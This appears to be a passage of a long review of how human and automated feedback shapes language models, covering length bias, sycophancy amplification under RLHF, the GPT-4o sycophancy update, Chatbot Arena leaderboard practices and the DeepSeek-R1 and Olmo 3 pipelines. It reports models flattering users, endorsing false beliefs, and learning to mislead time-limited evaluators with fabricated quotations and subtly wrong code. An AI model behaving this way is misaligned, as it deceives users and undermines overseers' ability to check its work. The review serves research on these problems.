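Length is the easiest bias to measure. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three sets of comparisons: human judgments of WebGPT's answers, votes on Stack Exchange answers, and synthetic preferences between dialogue responses. They sorted the outputs into bins of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. The rest of the overall rise came from longer outputs.

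They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded outputs only for being close to a target length, which they set above the SFT model's average length. As a further check, they drew eight outputs from the SFT model and kept the longest. The win rates come from language models that simulate human judges.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens, SFT | 100 | 203 | 59 |
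| Average length in tokens, PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against SFT, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against SFT, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate against SFT, longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward based only on length did about as well as one learned from preferences. Any bias the simulated judges may have toward long outputs can't fully explain this result, because on WebGPT questions, choosing the longest of eight outputs gave longer answers than the length-only policy (141 tokens against 118) but won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains the difference. It discourages padding and repetition, so the policy may have had to reach the target length by writing more descriptively.

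The reward model favored longer answers much more strongly than labelers did. People chose the longer of two WebGPT answers only 55.7% of the time, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The reward model was unsure about most comparisons, and its confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favored the longer answer. A weak but simple pattern can thus dominate a learned reward when the better reasons for labelers' choices are hard to learn.

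A confident tone is more troubling than length because it can hide errors. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo generated outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity, then had people mark the errors and rate overall quality. Assertiveness distorted the error labels, and people preferred the more assertive outputs. They also gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency in their overall ratings. A developer can't fully correct for tone by asking labelers to check facts separately, since tone affects the fact-checking too. The paper found only preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive.

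Labelers may also favor text that sounds familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes a finding by Zhang and colleagues (2025) that people tend to choose responses that a base model rates as more probable, even when the responses are matched for correctness. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias. A reward model that predicted labelers' choices perfectly would still have this bias.

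The formula for the best policy shows why even a slight bias of this kind could matter. Suppose labelers' scores include a small bonus of $c\log\rho(y\mid x)$ for likely text. Multiplying $\rho$ by $e^{r/\beta}$ then gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\rho(y\mid x)^{\,1+c/\beta}$$

At $c=0.1$, labelers would pick a response twice as likely as the alternative about 52% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from chance. At $\beta=0.1$, however, the exponent is 2. If the starting model chose among three equally good story ideas with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the best policy would choose them 78%, 20% and 2% of the time. This is one possible reason that responses lose variety after RLHF.

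### Agreement with the user

In research on language models, sycophancy means endorsing a user's belief when it is wrong. It is common. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarizes experiments in which models agreed with a wrong belief, stated plainly as in "I believe the answer is X," 63.7% of the time on average across seven model families. Family averages ranged from 46.6% to 95.1%. These figures don't show why the models agreed.

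In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause of sycophancy in human preference data. They described each pair of responses in the helpfulness comparisons from Bai and colleagues by 23 features, such as whether a response is truthful or matches the user's beliefs, and used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature predicted the labeler's choice with the others held constant. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. Labelers also favored truthful responses, so when the user is mistaken, training on this data encourages a model both to agree with the user and to be truthful.

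One difficulty is that agreement is often right. If a tenant correctly writes that the law requires landlords to return deposits, a good response agrees. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated warranted from unwarranted agreement in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. A language model graded how valid each claim was and how far the response endorsed it. On 299 test responses, its judgment of whether the agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

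They applied it to Bai and colleagues' data, to votes from Chatbot Arena, and to Community Alignment, which collects judgments from people in five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
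| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two responses were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, the labelers in Bai and colleagues' data chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. This weakens the idea that people generally like flattery and models learn it from them. Chatbot Arena users, however, strongly favored responses that endorsed bad moral claims, while the Community Alignment judges slightly disfavored them. The datasets differ in prompts, instructions and judges, so the comparison does not show which of these matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also note that data full of valid claims could teach a model to link agreement with reward in general, even if every label is right.

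A weak preference can still have a large effect after optimization. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Let $p$ be the probability that the starting model agrees with a user's false belief. For the best policy under a KL penalty, agreement changes by

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)}{Z}\,\big(m_{\text{agree}}-m_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

$m_{\text{agree}}$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses that agree, $m_{\text{correct}}$ is the same average over responses that correct the user, and $Z$ is the average over all responses. Agreement rises exactly when $m_{\text{agree}}$ is larger.

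Suppose a user writes that summer is warm because the Earth is closer to the sun, and the starting model agrees 30% of the time. Labelers prefer agreement over correction in 55% of comparisons, which implies a score gap of 0.20. If all agreeing responses share one score and all correcting responses another, the best policy agrees 34% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 76% at $\beta=0.1$. Optimization would amplify the opposite preference too, so if labelers preferred the correction 55% of the time, agreement would fall to about 5% at $\beta=0.1$.

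When scores vary among agreeing responses and among corrections, the effect of strong optimization depends mostly on the highest scores, because $e^{r/\beta}$ grows exponentially with $r$. A few agreeing responses with very high scores can then increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreeing with the user above correcting them. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or doubts the model's first one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-n sampling increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. Across all the questions, a PPO-trained model was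 more sycophantic than the corresponding SFT model.

The model wrote these responses under instructions to agree or correct, so they may differ from what a policy would write by itself. The theory also assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization. Still, the experiment links the direction of a reward's bias to the direction of the change in behavior, which a survey of finished models can't do.

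Training on a language model's scores can also cause sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on scores from a language model whose instructions stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. The trained model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that played down those values. The researchers had picked values likely to cause this, so the result doesn't show how common the effect is. Putting a matching profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement more, by 7 points across 14 models, without any training.

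### Wrong answers that convince people

The studies of bias mostly show that labelers reward the wrong features. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers to a question and argued for it. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs for problems from APPS.

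For the questions, the researchers trained one policy with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and another with a reward model based on human judgments of answers and arguments. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so during training they counted a program as correct if it passed the problem's two simplest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests in a pilot study.

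The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments. RLHF greatly changed the evaluators' judgments but barely changed how often the models were right.

| | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
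|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in outputs judged correct | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after RLHF | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. A developer looking only at approval would have concluded that all three models had improved.

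Several controls support Wen and colleagues' interpretation. Evaluators did not know which model had produced an output, and none saw the same question twice. The acceptance rates for wrong outputs cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise can't come from a change in which questions the model missed. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors after RLHF, so a few gullible people can't explain the rise either. Evaluators also didn't put in less effort after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on questions with either model and spent slightly longer on programs after RLHF. Finally, when the researchers rewarded correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which points to the reward rather than PPO as the cause.

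Before RLHF, the model often undermined its own wrong answers. It might defend one option and end up supporting the other, or invent irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more plausible. In one case it made up quotations with precise economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote, though the model had never seen those tests. These changes don't require an intention to deceive, since training made persuasive outputs more likely by rewarding them as if they were correct.

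Most people need around 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, so evaluators with three minutes could only search the passage for support. With more time, they would probably have caught more errors. But the task-specific reward was based on judgments from people with no time limit, and the policy trained on it still became more misleading to the time-limited evaluators.

Small models may also exaggerate the effect. A model that can't find the right answer can raise its reward only by making wrong answers look better, whereas a stronger model might raise it by answering correctly. The programming result is less direct evidence about RLHF because the experiment used a rule instead of a learned reward. In both tasks, labelers gave yes-or-no judgments of correctness, so the effect may differ in size for open-ended writing.

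### Remedies and their measured benefits

Larger reward models reduce overoptimization. Gao and colleagues found that $b'$ shrank steadily as the proxy grew, while $a'$ hardly changed. In the invented example, cutting $b'$ from 0.30 to 0.25 would raise the peak gold score from 1.14 to 1.51 and move the peak from 14 nats to 37. More comparisons also help, but proxies of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000.

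Collecting fresh labels as the policy changes should also help. Gao and colleagues derived, but did not test, that splitting the optimization into $k$ equal rounds with a new reward model for each would add $b'd\log k$ to the gold score if the coefficients stayed the same each time. Going from one round to two would then add as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimization but brings smaller gains each time.

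Developers can also combine several reward models, so that an output scores well only if most of them agree. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies in which this reduced overoptimization, though the title of one includes the caveat that such ensembles "do not eliminate reward hacking". Models trained on the same comparisons can share mistakes, which combining them doesn't correct.

All of these measures bring the reward closer to what labelers would choose, so if labelers favor confidently stated errors, a better reward model will give those errors higher scores too.

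Correcting for a known bias is more direct, but the results for length are mixed. Singhal and colleagues balanced their comparisons so that longer and shorter outputs won equally often. On Stack Exchange questions, outputs then averaged 148 tokens instead of 257, and simulated judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's 57% of the time. On dialogue, the corrected outputs won only 44% of the time. On WebGPT questions, the correction left the reward model barely better than chance. Subtracting a penalty for length made training fail on two of the three datasets. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that a length correction did not reduce overoptimization in DPO-like methods and may have made it worse.

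To counter sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derived a fixed penalty on agreeing, the smallest change to the reward that keeps agreement with false beliefs from rising. In the example about summer, the penalty would be 0.20, equal to the gap that labelers' choices had created. They did not train a policy with this penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. Any such penalty requires software that can recognize both a false belief and an endorsement of it. A policy trained to score well could learn to endorse false beliefs in ways the software misses.

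Better labeling addresses the cause of the problem. Stiennon and colleagues trained and supervised their labelers more closely, which brought them much nearer to the researchers' own standard. However, Wen and colleagues' evaluators had relevant experience, practiced on sample tasks and earned more for correct judgments, and RLHF still made their evaluations less accurate. Training can teach people what to look for, but they also need enough time to find it.

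Labelers could find errors faster with help, such as a model's written critique of the output, automatically generated tests, or a debate between two models. But Wen and colleagues point out that researchers had tested few of these methods on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that RLHF made more common in their experiment. A method for detecting such errors from a model's internal activations had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' programming model, which gives some reason for caution about the other methods.

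## What deployed models and developers' reports show

Most of the experiments so far used isolated prompts and judges who spent a few minutes on each response. Hundreds of millions of people use a commercial model such as ChatGPT, many of them repeatedly, so releasing one can expose faults that a short test would miss. A release provides much weaker evidence about causes than an experiment does, because developers change several parts of the training at once and choose what to disclose.

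### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

In a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin". OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2.

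According to the fuller account, OpenAI starts with SFT on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then runs reinforcement learning on several reward signals. It chooses these signals by considering whether responses are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its published rules for model behavior, and liked by users. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

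OpenAI did not say how it weighted the rewards, but an example with invented numbers shows how a modest extra reward can reverse a behavior. Suppose the main reward scores a response that corrects a user's mistake 0.3 higher than one that agrees with it, and the thumbs reward scores the agreeing response 0.4 higher. Their sum favors agreement by 0.1. If the starting model agrees 30% of the time, the best policy at $\beta=0.1$ agrees 2% of the time under the main reward alone and 54% under the sum.

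OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so the test relied on much the same signal as the new reward. Ziegler and colleagues had warned against this overlap between training and testing, though in their case the feedback came from labelers, not customers.

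Some expert testers had said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. None named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users in the trial had responded well, and it later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavior problems block a release even when A/B tests look good.

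The episode is consistent with the experiments in which optimization amplified a slight preference for agreement, but it does not show how much the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. Training the same update without the new reward would have tested that explanation, but neither account includes such a test.

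### Votes on public sites

Chatbot Arena, the voting site which supplied data for several of the earlier experiments, opened in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, with one score for each language model instead of one for each response. The ranking therefore measures which models visitors prefer on their own prompts. It reflects accuracy only as far as visitors notice errors.

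Visitors may also vote for a response because of its style. Analysts can adjust for this by adding differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula as separate terms. Suppose one model wins 60% of its votes against another, a score gap of 0.41, and its longer responses account for 0.30 of that gap. At equal length it would win about 53%. The adjustment covers only measured features, and it can also remove credit for real quality if the longer responses explain more.

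In 2025, a dispute arose over how developers used the site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 2 million votes and 243 models, and found that the site let some developers test several unreleased models privately and publish only the score they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private models tested by Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. They counted 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories over the same period.

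To test how much a developer could gain from this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the difference, but a developer who can hide the lower score still benefits from it. If these are 95% margins, the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 22 points too high on average.

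Real variants differ in quality as well as luck. Two versions of a larger model that had both done well in internal tests scored 1,059 and 1,097. Choosing the better one partly selects a model that voters prefer, so some of the gain is real, but the practice is unfair to developers who can submit only once. The size of the advantage is uncertain. The paper puts the simulated gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

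The Llama 4 entry also raised doubt about whether people were voting on the model Meta had released. Singh and colleagues note that the site did not guarantee that a model on its leaderboard matched the publicly available one, and they cite press coverage of Llama 4 Maverick. They could not measure how much Meta gained from selection because they had no access to the private models' scores. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which has its own models on the site.

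The prompts and votes are also useful for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the site's share of a fixed amount of fine-tuning data from zero to 70%, their model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. A high rank can therefore partly reflect training on the kinds of prompts that visitors type. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable parameters had received 30% between them.

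### Rewards checked by a program

Software can check the answers to many problems in mathematics and programming, so developers don't need people to vote on them. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how much training with such checks could improve a base model without SFT or human comparisons. They put each question into a template for a conversation between a user and an assistant. The model received one reward for matching a reference answer in mathematics or passing test cases in programming, and another for marking off its reasoning from its answer.

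They trained the model with GRPO, a relative of PPO that needs no value function. For each question the policy writes 16 responses, and the algorithm compares each reward $r_i$ with the others in the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If four of the 16 responses are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each correct response has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the policy learns nothing from the question.

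DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Guo and colleagues avoided learned rewards for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in long training runs.

This result does not show that a model can do without human feedback altogether. Guo and colleagues noticed that some web pages in the pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Those models had presumably gone through RLHF, so it may have influenced the base model through their answers. This also complicates the mismatch claim, since the web now contains more text written like an assistant's response than it did when OpenAI pretrained GPT-2.

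DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses were also unpleasant to read. They sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and open-ended questions. To make DeepSeek-R1, the researchers first fine-tuned the base model on several thousand examples of readable reasoning. Human annotators had rewritten some of these in a conversational style, and a language model had rewritten more in the same style, which people then checked. During reinforcement learning, the researchers also rewarded the model for using a higher share of words in the right language. This slightly lowered its performance, but they accepted that because people prefer readable text.

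The last stage of training added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows scores before and after it.

| Test | How responses are scored | R1-Zero | R1 before last stage | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Reference answers | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Test cases | 50.0 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (explicit constraints) | Program | 46.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
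| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Language model, adjusted for length | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (chat) | Language model | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The gains in this stage were largest on the chat tests. Guo and colleagues used the learned rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead the policy to exploit the reward model.

### Judges that are language models

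The helpfulness reward came from comparisons, as in RLHF, but a language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the pairs of responses, following written instructions. It had to write its own answer first, look for mistakes in both responses, and then consider whether they were helpful, relevant and concise, and creative where that mattered. It then chose one of five verdicts, ranging from the first response being much better to the second being much better.

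Guo and colleagues had the judge model compare each pair of responses four times, in random order, because a model may favor whichever response comes first. They kept only pairs with a clear difference and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses, which left 66,000 pairs for training the reward model. The judge's instructions followed the format used for ArenaHard, so the large gain on that test may partly reflect the policy learning to write responses that a similar judge rates highly.

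Written instructions have an advantage over thousands of clicks because people can read, debate and change them. But what the judge model counts as "helpful" in each case still depends on its own training. If that training used human feedback, people's preferences, including their biases, may reach the new model indirectly. This is a reasonable inference, but the DeepSeek report does not trace this influence.

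### A fully documented pipeline

Commercial developers rarely publish enough detail to show where each training signal came from. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters for which the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate versions. The models were trained with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. None of the preference pairs described for the DPO stage came from people comparing responses.

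For many pairs, the researchers took one response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and another from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and labeled the larger model's response as the winner without comparing the two. This label will sometimes be wrong, but DPO on the pairs raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 70.3 to 72.9, while further SFT on the winning responses lowered it to 64.5. The model had already learned from better examples than the winning responses, so it gained from the contrast between the two responses in each pair, not from copying the winner.

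For the chat version, Ettinger and colleagues added pairs judged by a GPT model. Their first attempt brought no improvement over an older dataset, probably because most of the responses came from strong models and were too similar in quality. They then made sure to include responses from weak models, and used the worst response as the loser in each pair. The average score rose from 55.4 to 57.4, and to 60.4 when they combined these pairs with the Qwen3 pairs.

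Both kinds of pairs favored long responses, so the researchers limited the difference in length to 100 tokens for chat. The limit lowered scores on mathematics tests, but staff who tried the models almost always preferred the shorter responses. After reinforcement learning, the version with the limit also did better on the tests.

During reinforcement learning, programs checked the answers to mathematics problems, ran code, and tested whether responses obeyed explicit constraints. For general chat, a Qwen3 model scored each response from 0 to 1, sometimes with a reference answer. The researchers dropped the KL penalty and reported that this caused neither overoptimization nor instability. Guo and colleagues had loosened it by replacing the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. The penalty may matter less when a program checks the answer, since a correct answer is still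 correct however far the policy has moved from the reference model. However, the language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero suggests that training still needs some way to keep responses readable.

The table shows how the 7-billion-parameter chat model changed at each stage.

| Test | SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| HumanEvalPlus (programming) | 69.8 | 72.9 | 77.2 |
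| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |

Training on preferences doubled the chat score and also improved mathematics, where answers are right or wrong. Reinforcement learning then improved the skills that programs could check, but scores for chat and factual questions fell. The training data differed between stages, so these changes can't be attributed to the algorithms alone.

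### What developers disclose about human feedback

These reports differ in how much they reveal about the part people play.

| Model | Disclosed source of preferences | Disclosed role of people | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2025) | Several reward signals, including users' thumbs | Writing some ideal responses, rating responses, testing before release | Weights of the signals, amount of human data |
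| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3's judgments for helpfulness | Rewriting and checking example reasoning | Who labeled responses as safe or unsafe |
| Olmo 3 | Model size and a GPT judge | Writing many of the prompts, trying out candidate versions | How human feedback shaped the models that supplied responses and judgments |

Preference training remained part of these pipelines, but human comparisons were no longer its only source of data, and Olmo 3 used no new ones. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists a DPO stage for OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5, another open model, but the use of DPO does not show whether people made the comparisons. The Olmo pipeline also does not show that commercial developers have stopped paying labelers. OpenAI was using feedback from its customers in 2025, and companies may have changed their methods since.

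### What a program cannot check

A program can check a response when there is a test that every good response passes and bad ones fail. If a tenant asks for a polite letter of under 200 words that mentions the deposit, software can count the words and search for "deposit". Such checks can't show whether the letter is firm without being rude, or whether it omits the fact most likely to persuade the landlord. Comparing the text with a reference letter would have the same problems as ROUGE.

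When Ettinger and colleagues trained a model with rewards only for obeying explicit constraints, which software can check, it got better at obeying them, but its chat score fell. Adding other tasks, including chat responses scored by a language model, kept the chat score high without losing the gain on constraints.

A program can measure the length of a summary, a story or personal advice and sometimes check its facts, but someone still has to decide which facts matter and whether the tone suits the reader. Some of these decisions depend on who is asking, so even a perfect fact-checker could not make them.

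Some mathematics is also hard to check. Guo and colleagues left proofs out of their training because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. Software can compare the final number in a competition problem with a reference answer, but matching a proof's conclusion to a known result doesn't verify the proof, since one false step can invalidate it. Software can verify proofs written in a formal language.

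For tasks without a reliable check, Guo and colleagues used human annotation to create examples for supervised fine-tuning and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps. They considered much longer training on such tasks an open problem.
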